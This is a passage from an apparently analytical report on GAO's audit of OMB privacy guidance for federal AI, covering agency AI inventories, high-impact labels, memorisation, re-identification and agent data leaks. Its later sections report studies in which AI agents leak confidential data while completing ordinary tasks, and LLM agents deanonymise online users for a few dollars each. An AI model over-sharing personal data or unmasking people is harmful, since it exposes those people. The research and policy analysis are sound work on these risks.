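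A stricter assessor could reasonably give OMB no full ratings, six partial ratings and four ratings of "not addressed", the last for the topics GAO rated partial without citing anything specific to privacy. Raising any of GAO's eight partial ratings to full would be much harder to justify, because GAO identified a specific gap in each case. Two full ratings out of ten is therefore a poor measure of how well OMB did, but a better measure would probably make the guidance look worse.

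### Did OMB really name no privacy risks?

GAO's finding on risks is too sweeping. OMB named one privacy risk, and a particularly important one for AI, when it warned in M-25-21 that models may reveal their training data. GAO knew about the passage, because its discussion of auditing cites the passage's footnote.

OMB also lists "AI outputs that are inaccurate or misleading" as a source of risk in Section 7. Inaccurate output is one of GAO's ten privacy risks, though OMB does not describe it as a privacy risk. At least two of the ten therefore appear in M-25-21 in some form.

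A narrower version of the finding is correct. GAO asked which risks agencies should consider "when updating their policies", and OMB's paragraph ordering that update gives no examples for privacy. OMB also does not list the known privacy risks in any one place. An official would have to notice the warning about models elsewhere in the memorandum and then work out that it also matters for the agency's privacy policy.

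GAO could have made a stronger point about Section 7 of OMB's guidance. OMB deliberately excluded the privacy of training data and inputs from the guidance, but GAO treated that limit as an admission that OMB's list of risks is incomplete.

### Which documents and agencies did GAO leave out?

GAO assessed OMB's guidance as of January 2026 but did not include M-26-04, the December 2025 memorandum on "unbiased" AI. The omission makes little difference because the memorandum has no privacy provisions. Its closest provision to filling a gap GAO identified covers language models that agencies build themselves. OMB expects agencies to document how they trained and evaluated these models, but the purpose is to show that the models are truthful and politically neutral.

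It is harder to explain why GAO left out M-03-22, OMB's 2003 guidance on PIAs. GAO says it chose the two AI memoranda and three other applicable documents they cite. One of those memoranda, M-25-21, also cites M-03-22, in a footnote to its rules on AI impact assessments. GAO says it excluded guidance that did not apply, such as a memorandum on regulating AI outside government. That reason doesn't fit M-03-22, which covers how agencies should review their handling of personal information when they build or buy IT, according to the official summary, *Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E–Government Act of 2002*. GAO also describes Circular A-130, from 2016, as OMB's most recent guidance on PIAs, but the Federal Privacy Council still lists the 2003 memorandum alongside it.

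If GAO had included M-03-22, OMB would have received more credit on transparency, because the memo requires agencies to update PIAs when new privacy risks arise. But a full rating still would not have been justified. GAO's complaint was that OMB doesn't explain how a PIA should deal with AI, and OMB wrote M-03-22 two decades before agencies began to use chatbots.

OMB also seems to have seen room for improvement. In January 2024 it asked the public for ideas on PIAs and AI. That November, OMB officials told GAO that they had reviewed the responses but had no plan yet to issue new guidance. GAO had received no further news by January 2026.

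GAO included Circular A-130 in its assessment, but its published reasons mention the circular only in a footnote, and nearly all the text they cite comes from the two AI memoranda. Readers can't tell how much credit GAO gave OMB for its general privacy rules. This matters because OMB's best defence is that those rules already cover AI. GAO can fairly answer that it gave OMB the chance to make that case and OMB didn't take it.

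The audit's most important limit is that GAO assessed only OMB. It interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce and the National Science Foundation, but only because Biden's order had given those agencies privacy tasks. An agency might have good rules of its own for storing sensitive data or testing models. GAO predicts that without more direction agencies "will be hindered in protecting privacy", but it gives no example of an agency that exposed someone's data or delayed a project because of a gap in OMB's guidance.

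### Do agencies need more guidance?

The best evidence that agencies want help is the survey for GAO's *Privacy* (2022). Of the 24 large agencies, 20 had difficulty applying privacy requirements to new technologies. Only a lack of resources was a more common problem, affecting 21. Seventeen had difficulty hiring privacy staff, and 14 had difficulty training them.

Some of the agencies' explanations match what the experts said in 2025. Officials at the US Agency for International Development told GAO that they had to determine whether harmless data became PII when combined with other data, and whether a new system counted as a system of records. Treasury officials complained of "outdated federal guidance". Interior officials wanted more government-wide training and collaboration.

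The survey is weaker evidence for new guidance than it first appears. GAO reported that 13 agencies blamed missing guidance or a lack of expertise, but it didn't separate the two, so readers can't tell how many agencies wanted guidance. The question covered cloud services and other new technologies as well as AI. The agencies also answered before OMB had issued any of its 2024 or 2025 memoranda, when there was much less guidance on AI.

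GAO reported similar complaints two years later in *Information Technology* (2024), which examined how the same 24 agencies protect civil rights and civil liberties when they collect, share and use personal data. Twelve agencies cited the complexity of handling these protections with new technologies, and 11 said they lacked staff with the right skills, according to the news site The Record. Only eight of the 24 said a government-wide law or guidance would make protection more consistent, and one hoped it would end the "hodge-podge approach", the trade publication MeriTalk reported. These answers too predate the current memoranda. GAO suggested that Congress direct a federal body to issue government-wide guidance or regulations, but Congress had not acted by March 2026.

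The 2022 report also has evidence of what happens when OMB gives agencies only general instructions. GAO checked how well the 24 agencies had set up the privacy programmes that OMB requires. All 24 had full procedures for PIAs and had defined what privacy officials should do after a data breach. But only 10 had fully developed a strategy for managing privacy risk, and 14 had a complete strategy for monitoring their privacy controls. OMB had asked for this kind of risk management six years earlier, in Circular A-130.

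Agencies thus did better on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones. This partly supports GAO's view that agencies need specific guidance, although the well-defined tasks may be easier, and some of them are older. It also suggests that agencies would face the same staff shortage in carrying out new guidance. At most agencies, the senior official for privacy had another main job, often as chief information officer. At the Department of Homeland Security, 35 per cent of the posts in the privacy office were vacant.

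The case against more detailed guidance is that existing rules already protect personal data, whatever technology an agency uses, and that every new rule slows useful work. OMB wants AI risk policies to contain the fewest requirements needed for trustworthy use, in line with the White House's complaints about bureaucracy. A detailed list of risks could also become outdated quickly, and busy officials might treat it as complete.

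GAO's own panel partly supported this argument. The experts recommended technology-neutral privacy rules because flexible principles stay relevant as AI changes and can reduce "rulemaking delays and burdens", in GAO's summary. But they also wanted clearer requirements for PIAs and standard measures of AI's effect on privacy, so they did not think principles alone were enough.

Someone still has to work out what principles mean for a particular system. A law journal article on the 2024 and 2025 guidance, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), uses the term "intermediate instruments" for the governance tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures officials can act on. Biometric Update's *Key privacy gaps in Washington’s AI policy not addressed, audit find* similarly interprets GAO's report as saying that the government has a privacy framework, but OMB has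 not made it specific enough for AI.

OMB has filled in such details for earlier technologies. According to the Federal Privacy Council's list, OMB issued separate privacy guidance in 2010 on tools that measure web traffic and on agencies' use of outside websites and applications. A model PIA for those sites and applications followed in 2011. OMB did not consider its general rules sufficient then, and AI raises harder questions than a government social media page.

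The argument about speed is also weaker against what GAO proposed. Giving agencies examples of risks adds no approval step, and a privacy official who knows what to look for may finish a review sooner. If 24 agencies each have to work out how to test a model without exposing the data, they will duplicate a lot of effort, which OMB says it wants to avoid. But neither OMB nor GAO has measured how much time privacy guidance adds or saves, and some of the eight items could become burdensome. Metrics, for example, could easily turn into another annual reporting exercise.

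The case for new guidance is strongest for privacy impact assessments (PIAs). The E-Government Act already requires OMB to issue guidance on the law's privacy provisions, as OMB stated in M-03-22. In 2022 GAO recommended that OMB help agencies share information and best practices on PIAs, and on applying privacy rules to new technologies. OMB agreed to both recommendations, but by March 2024 it had given GAO no evidence that it had carried out either.

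## How do federal agencies use AI on personal data?

GAO judged OMB's guidance without examining the AI systems that agencies run. The main public record of those systems is the AI use case inventory, a list of AI uses that most agencies must publish each year. Agencies reported 3,611 uses in the newest edition, which covers 2025, up from 2,133 in 2024 and 710 in 2023 (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*). Agencies write their own entries, and when GAO checked 20 inventories in 2023, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Agencies now leave fewer required answers blank, but the figures still include only the uses that agencies disclose.

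### How much AI do agencies report?

Part of the 69 per cent growth in 2025 comes from a change in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects that it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The other agencies still added about 1,000 uses. (The growth of 105 per cent in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) starts from an older 2024 total of 1,757.)

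Fewer than a third of the listed uses were in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party tally of OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots and 1,479 uses that agencies were still developing or buying. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It also omits AI deployed through DOGE, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

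Agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact, about 12 per cent of the total. In 2024, they put 351 uses, or 16 per cent, in the two older categories that OMB merged to create the label. Agencies apply the label very unevenly, as AI Analytics' figures for seven of them show.

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact uses |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 |
| NASA | 425 | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 |
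| Energy | 340 | 29 |
| Justice | 314 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 |

The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its AI uses high-impact, although 89 support health and medical services. Many of the 89 may not directly affect decisions about patients but may still handle their data, so the number of high-impact uses is a poor guide to how much personal information agencies process with AI.

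A count of the uses that involve personally identifiable information (PII) would be a better guide. OMB collects this information for individual entries in the inventory, but neither FedScoop's summary nor AI Analytics' gives a total for uses that involve PII or for uses with a privacy impact assessment.

### What does OMB's inventory form ask about privacy?

The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has one question about PII: whether the AI use involves PII "that is maintained by the agency". An agency might read this as excluding personal data that a vendor holds or that a tool finds on the public internet. OMB also asks for a description of the data used to train or evaluate the model, and for any demographic variables the model uses.

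Agencies must link to the privacy impact assessment (PIA) "if publicly available", but OMB doesn't ask whether one exists. A blank could mean that the system needs no PIA, that the agency hasn't published it, or that nobody wrote one. Counting the links would show how many AI uses have a published PIA, but not how many lack a required one.

For deployed high-impact AI, OMB asks more. The agency must describe the potential impacts and say whether it monitors the system for harm to privacy, among other things. Even here, OMB doesn't ask:

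- what kinds of personal data the AI uses, and about how many people
- why the agency originally collected the data, and which law allows the new use
- whether a vendor can see or keep the data
- whether anyone has tested the model for leaks

OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, unless a use is high-impact. These uses include transcribing meetings and interviews, sorting incoming email, summarising long reports and drafting documents. Staff can easily put personal information into any of these tools, but the agency only has to certify that it uses AI for the task.

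### Generative AI

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content in response to a request. At 11 agencies, the number of uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, though more than half were still being planned, purchased or developed. About 61 per cent supported internal work such as writing, searching for information and summarising reports.

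Officials at 10 of 12 agencies (the same 11 plus the Department of Defense) told GAO that existing federal policy, such as privacy policy, could be an obstacle to adopting generative AI. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) said privacy rules can stop agencies from sharing information, which makes it harder to work together on AI's risks. These complaints can be consistent with GAO's later finding that OMB gives too little privacy guidance, since an official who doesn't know how an old rule applies to a chatbot may avoid the chatbot.

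All 12 agencies restricted generative AI in some way. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies, allowed staff to use commercial tools only with publicly available information. VA banned staff from entering sensitive VA data into public web-based tools. These limits depend on staff noticing when a document contains personal information.

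Agencies have also introduced approved chatbots on a large scale. OMB official Eric Ueland said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the large agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

Some approved tools do handle personal data. In its PIA for USAi, an AI assistant, GSA says that information about staff, contractors and the public may appear in prompts, uploaded files, the AI's answers and users' feedback. Employees include personal information in their requests, for example when they ask for help with a letter, but GSA doesn't set out to collect data on any particular group through USAi. The Treasury Department (2026) assessed ChatGPT Enterprise in February 2026, under its policy of writing a privacy assessment for any system that maintains PII.

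### Health, immigration, benefits and hiring

VA uses AI to help review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA describes these tools as assisting with reviews, so clinicians presumably make the final diagnosis. GAO found that VA has also been developing generative AI to analyse patients' medical images and write summary diagnostic reports.

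Immigration officers use AI more directly on people they meet. Mobile Fortify, an app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced in May 2025, lets agents capture images of a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches, according to a third-party copy of DHS's inventory entry, *Mobile Fortify*. The records include passport photos, visa files and criminal justice databases, and the results include names and dates of birth, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

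The agent decides what to do with a match. Das and colleagues found that inventory entries often name who can review or correct an AI's output, but rarely explain how officials weigh that output against other evidence. DHS labels Mobile Fortify high-impact and says it involves personally identifiable information. In January 2026, eight months after ICE began using the app, DHS still listed its testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeal process as "in progress".

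DHS treats another ICE tool differently. ELITE, made by the data company Palantir, uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants and criminal histories for officers who carry out deportations. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS says ELITE isn't high-impact because it produces only standardised addresses, which aren't a principal basis for decisions about individuals. But an address can be highly sensitive because officers may use it to find someone.

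The Social Security Administration reports 17 AI uses in service delivery and benefits processing, about half its inventory. The Internal Revenue Service uses chatbots and voicebots to answer taxpayers' questions, according to GAO's *The Federal Government Has Increased Its AI Use* (2026). These bots may receive sensitive financial details, but they don't decide anything about the taxpayer, who chooses what to do with the answer.

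ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 in January 2026 to read résumés and score job candidates. It labelled the tool high-impact, which implies that the scores were a principal basis for decisions about applicants. ICE had not finished testing the tool or assessing its impact when it started using it, and had retired the tool by July.

### Is AI that screens job applicants high-impact?

In the August memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Office of Personnel Management (OPM) Director Kupor (2026) explains why OMB's presumption that pre-employment screening is high-impact generally does not apply to AI that helps evaluate applicants.

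Screening clearly affects people's access to employment, so the argument is about whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. Kupor says it generally isn't if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the result. The official's own review has to justify the decision, so a signature alone isn't enough.

An AI tool might read an application and report that the applicant lacks a year of required experience. OPM would typically not consider this use high-impact if an official reads the whole application, reaches the same conclusion and records the evidence for it. But the agency should treat the use as high-impact if the official copies the AI's explanation into the file without checking it.

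OPM applies the same reasoning to AI that scores and ranks candidates. An agency can avoid the high-impact label if an official can trace each score to the agency's approved scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and then reviews the result against the application. If nobody can trace the scores, the use is probably high-impact even when an official certifies them.

Without the label, an agency doesn't have to follow OMB's minimum practices for that use, such as testing, the AI impact assessment and monitoring. It must still process applicants' data only in authorised tools with the applicable Privacy Act and PIA protections, keep records that auditors can check, and let applicants who are found ineligible seek reconsideration.

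OPM's reading is consistent with OMB's text, but it is difficult in practice. OPM's exemption depends on officials reading every application in full, and AI saves the most time when they don't have to. OPM is also pressing agencies to hire faster. Hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and the target is 80. Officials may therefore start to rely on the AI's summaries, and each agency is largely responsible for noticing if they do.

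OPM argues that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that a tool can significantly affect an outcome without being labeled high-impact. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but its assessments are not official OMB decisions, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

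Agencies were already arguing in other fields that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk status, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Agencies made the "principal basis" argument for more than half of the 32. Das and colleagues, who matched more entries, found that 44 of 272 higher-risk uses had lost that status. For most of the 44, agencies gave either no reason or a stock sentence.

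The agencies may be right despite these figures, because some of the tools may have only a minor role. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to judge whether AI is part of a decision process at all. But that test could also cover many trivial uses, such as software that sorts applications by date.

### Did agencies meet the April 2026 deadline?

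Many agencies seemed far from ready to apply the minimum practices by 3 April 2026. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. The safeguards themselves may have been in place, but the public can't check without that information.

Some figures make the situation look worse than it was. For example, AI Analytics found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses, but the 445 include pilots and unfinished systems, for which agencies didn't have to say whether they had one.

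Around the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories. The table shows what it found at some of them.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it complied and had paused or ended any use that did not |
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had safeguards, but its inventory listed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
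| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not posted an updated inventory |

The missing updates from Homeland Security and Justice were the most serious, because those two departments have 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. Labor's only high-impact use was a tool that removes personally identifiable information.

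Few agencies reported waivers. FedScoop found one in use at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived the independent review, even though it didn't classify the tool as high-impact.

DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. It had filled in most of the safeguard information for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July to the uses with no safeguards on record. A late inventory entry can't show whether the safeguards were in place by the deadline.

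DHS also removed some information. Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE moved a licence plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although DHS said the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also gave no reason and deleted the tool's safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress".

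## How can an AI system expose or misuse personal data?

The AI systems in the federal inventory can harm people's privacy even when they work as intended. GAO's 12 experts named ten ways this could happen. The table lists them with the main kind of evidence for each.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improper disclosure | AI infers sensitive facts from raw data and reveals them | Experiments |
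| Invasion of privacy from data aggregation | AI combines scattered details into a revealing profile | Experiments |
| Data re-identification | AI matches anonymised data to real people | Experiments |
| Increased accessibility to sensitive information | Information reaches more people than intended | Experiments and real incidents |
| Lack of security over data | Poor storage leads to breaches | Real incidents |
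| Data persistence | Data stay in an AI system and are hard to remove | Some experiments |
| Secondary use of data | An organisation uses data for a new purpose | Mainly expert judgement |
| Lack of transparency about data use | People get no notice of the use and no control over it | Expert judgement |
| Lack of transparency in AI decisions | A model relies on personal data without the person's knowledge | Expert judgement |
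| Deceptive or inaccurate outputs | False text or images harm someone | Experiments show errors; the harm rests on expert judgement |

Most of these risks also exist without AI. A clerk can send a file to the wrong person, and an agency can reuse a database for a purpose nobody agreed to. The experts argued that AI makes such problems worse because it processes huge amounts of data quickly and in ways that go beyond the data's original purpose. The main problem AI adds is memorisation, in which a model stores pieces of its training data. Memorisation can lead to both improper disclosure and data persistence, but GAO does not mention it in any of its ten definitions.

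### Models can memorise training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. The model usually learns general patterns this way, such as how official letters tend to begin. But sometimes the weights encode a passage so closely that the model can reproduce it word for word. A user who enters the start of that passage may receive the rest.

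In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with books. They took 200 books from a dataset that several developers are known to have used for training, and tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.

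That probability is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token, so it is normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would reproduce the whole passage only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole text.

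A famous novel is a poor stand-in for a case file, though, because it is copied and quoted all over the internet. Earlier research reviewed in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models memorise repeated text more readily. A 2021 study from the same literature showed that models can reproduce their training data, including personal information.

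Luo and colleagues doubt that language models often reproduce contact details from their training data. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from a public web dataset and tested three models trained on it. Given the text just before each address or number, the largest model correctly completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers.

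In most of those cases, the text they entered already revealed much of the answer. A model given a person's name and employer can often guess the email address without having memorised it. Many of the correct phone numbers came after a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues counted only cases without such hints, the success rate fell almost to zero. They also tried membership inference, which tests whether a model's training data included a particular record, and did little better than chance.

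The largest model in one of the two studies has 13 billion weights, compared with 70 billion in the Llama model, and larger models tend to memorise more. Together, the studies suggest that a model is unlikely to reveal a phone number that appeared once on the web, but may reproduce text that appeared many times.

Fine-tuning, which neither study covers, should worry agencies most. It means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of documents, such as an agency's own files. The 2026 paper *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* studies personal details that appear only in a model's inputs. For example, a model trained to sort medical notes by urgency never has to write a patient's name, but it may still memorise names from the notes. The paper examines how memorisation depends on the size of the model, the language, the task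 and how often a detail recurs.

*TRAP* (2026) uses student essays that contain real names, phone numbers and ID numbers, and other test data that include diagnoses. In one test, the researchers remove the source file and check whether the fine-tuned model can still fill in a personal detail. This test is much closer to what an agency would need to know than a test of whether a model can recite a novel.

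### Models can infer facts that nobody recorded

A model can also reveal personal information that appears nowhere in its data. Suppose a man asks an agency's chatbot whether he can park near a certain clinic three mornings a week, and whether dialysis patients can claim travel costs. The chatbot could infer his diagnosis and narrow down where he lives, though he stated neither. It can do this because certain words and facts often occur together in its training text.

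*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes 2023 research showing that large models could predict traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85 per cent accuracy. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking stated or inferred about users from their conversations. Inferences about where a user lived received high scores in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent for inferences about family composition.

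An AI system's inferences may expose an illness that a person chose not to mention, or attribute an illness to someone who doesn't have it. The agency never asked for this information, so its privacy impact assessment may not cover it.

An AI system can infer more about people when an organisation combines data from several sources. GAO's experts agreed that this aggregation is a major concern. GAO's example is China's social credit system, which reportedly draws on surveillance cameras, financial documents, social media and health records. The example shows what a government might attempt, but it isn't evidence about what US agencies do.

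### How few details identify a person?

Organisations often remove names from data before they share them. The remaining details may still identify people, and simple arithmetic shows why. The United States has about 40,000 ZIP codes (postcodes). If people's ages run from 0 to 80, there are about 29,200 possible dates of birth. With two sexes, the number of combinations is:

40,000 × 29,200 × 2 ≈ 2.3 billion

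About 330 million people live in the country, so there are roughly seven combinations for each person. Some people will still share a combination by chance, just as two pupils in a class may share a birthday. If the population were spread evenly, the chance that nobody else had a given person's combination would be:

(1 − 1/2,336,000,000)^330,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.141) ≈ 0.87

About 87 per cent of people would therefore share their combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date with no one else. The result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Hayes (2014), a science writer, also got 87 per cent assuming fewer people, fewer ZIP codes and a wider range of birth dates. Cook got 84 to 86 per cent in *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* by simulating an area with 9,330 residents.

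The actual figure is lower because people are not spread evenly across ZIP codes. The average ZIP code in this calculation has 8,250 residents. Two ZIP codes with 15,500 and 1,000 residents would have the same average, but 77 per cent of residents would be unique in the larger one and 98 per cent in the smaller. Since nearly everyone lives in the larger one, the overall figure falls to 78 per cent. In a ZIP code with 30,000 residents, it would be about 60 per cent.

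How easily someone can be singled out also depends on their age. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) found that people of about 20 are the hardest to single out, because many of them are concentrated in university towns. The risk rises quickly after age 50.

Estimates based on census data differ. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney put the share of people who are unique at 87 per cent in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). Golle calculated 63 per cent for the 2000 census, and 61 per cent for the 1990 census that Sweeney had used. He could not fully explain the gap, but suspected it came partly from the lack of detailed 1990 figures by ZIP code. The table compares Golle's results with Sweeney's, as summarised in the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*.

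| Known details, besides sex | Sweeney, 1990 census | Golle, 2000 census |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code and full date of birth | 87% | 63% |
| Town and full date of birth | 53% | No estimate |
| County and full date of birth | 18% | 15% |

Golle's figure is safer to use because he published his method in enough detail for others to check it. He also estimates that ZIP code, sex, and month and year of birth, without the day, single out only about 4 per cent of people. If the month is also missing, the share falls to 0.2 per cent.

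To identify a person whose details are unique in a dataset, someone still has to find a second dataset that contains the same details and a name. In 1997, Sweeney took hospital records that had been released for statistical purposes, compared them with a list of voters, and found the records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, who confirmed the match.

Voter lists are incomplete, so the method often fails. Hayes describes a later study in which Sweeney and two colleagues tried to identify 579 volunteers in a genetics project from their ZIP codes, birth dates and sex. They matched 130 volunteers to unique entries in voter lists and named at least 121 correctly, or about 21 per cent of the 579. That share is far below either estimate of how many people have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex.

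People are easier to identify from more detailed records. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) that 15 demographic details would be enough to correctly identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset. Three details can be enough in child cancer care, where the name of a specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify a patient even after a hospital has removed all the standard identifiers, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026).

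### Language models make re-identification cheaper

Those matches didn't require AI, but they did require data organized in tables. To identify the writer of anonymous posts, a person had to read them, note the clues and search for someone who fit, but language models can now do this.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, from what they had written. The users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of each user's writing. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67 per cent), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

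In a second experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. They set the system to give a match only when its confidence was very high, so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct. It found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older matching method, which the researchers adapted from a study of Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

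Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were probably easier to find than most, because people who link their accounts to their real names may not have been trying to hide. The share of people found could therefore be much lower in practice. The researchers expect the rate of false matches to change less, since a careful system should return no match when the evidence is weak.

They also ran a harder test on interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two incorrectly. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain of them. An agency that publishes complaints or public comments with the names removed could expose the writers in the same way, particularly if they describe unusual jobs or events.

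Identification gets harder as the number of candidates grows. When Lermen and colleagues allowed 10 per cent of matches to be wrong, their system found 68 per cent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. A small test can therefore make a technique look more effective than it would be across a whole country. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* describes how to predict the drop from a small sample, and suggests border control as one use for the method.

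### Assistants and agents can share too much

A chatbot that has no access to files can reveal only what is in its training data or what users type into it. An AI agent can search email, calendars and documents, and send messages or edit files for its user. Even if nobody hacks the system, an agent writing an update for a manager, for example, may collect everything that seems relevant and include something the manager has no right to see.

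Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 AI agents 117 everyday tasks. Each task included information the agent had to share and information it had to leave out. In one, a user wanted to send a colleague a list of office supplies, but the shopping list also contained personal items. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked something in more than half the tasks, and the average leak rate was 67.9 per cent.

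Agents that did their tasks well did not necessarily protect confidential information. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the required information in 97 per cent of tasks but leaked confidential information in 98 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shared the required information in 81 per cent and leaked confidential information in 14 per cent.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with newer models. The researchers tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email and shared documents, which they filled with invented personal data. The best agent leaked data in 32.5 per cent of tasks and the worst in 94.4 per cent. In one case a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sent details of the candidate's background check to the hiring manager.

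The agents were better at protecting information that is obviously sensitive. On average they leaked credit card details in 17.1 per cent of cases and Social Security numbers in 29.4 per cent, but booking details in 76.5 per cent and personal preferences in 84.7 per cent. An agency that checked only for Social Security numbers would miss most of these leaks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) also found that most leaks happen when an agent completes its task but shares more than it should, so the agency couldn't rely on users' reports of failed tasks to find them.

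Both studies show that agents can leak private information while following normal instructions, even when no one attacks them or asks for that information. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because both teams chose or rewrote tasks to make leaks more likely. Goel and Gurevych say their rates are better for comparing agents than for predicting real leaks.

An assistant can also give records to the wrong user if it can search files that the user isn't allowed to open. This kind of access failure isn't new, but an assistant makes it easier for people to see restricted records by accident. An employee who might never have found a badly protected folder could now receive its contents in answer to a simple question.

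Three incidents reported in October 2026 had even simpler causes:

- Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an AI tool that it had not approved, according to Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*.
- The AI service 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents, as Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, reported. More than 144,000 chat logs contained personal information, though nobody had confirmed any malicious access, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026).
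- Researchers found thousands of shared chats from Meta's Muse assistant in public internet records, some with data on employees' absences, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026). Reading them required no hacking skills, as Wilkins (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*, noted.

None of the three leaks involved a federal agency, and none depended on anything a model had learned. Ordinary software has similar leaks. AI adds to the risk mainly because people give chatbots a lot of personal information, often in whole documents, and the services may store it. Experts GAO consulted for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also named data privacy as a challenge for organisations that use AI to defend their networks.

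### Reuse and persistence

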